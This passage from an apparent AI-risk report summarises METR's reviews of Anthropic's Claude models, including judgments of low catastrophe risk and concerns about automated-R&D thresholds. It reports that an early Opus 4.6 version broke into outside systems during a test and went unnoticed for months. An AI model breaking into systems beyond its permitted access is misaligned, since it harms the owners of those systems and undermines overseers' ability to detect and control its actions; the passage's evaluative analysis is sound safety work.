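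METR's earlier reviews reached similar conclusions. In October 2025, METR judged the risk from Claude Opus 4 low, citing its limited abilities. The following March, METR (2026) called the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 very low but not negligible, partly because people had used the model for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic discovered in August that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems during a test in January. This shows that a serious incident can go unnoticed for months, though it happened before release and so doesn't contradict METR's point about public use.

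An argument from weakness also has to be made again for each more capable model. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through speeding up AI research, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.
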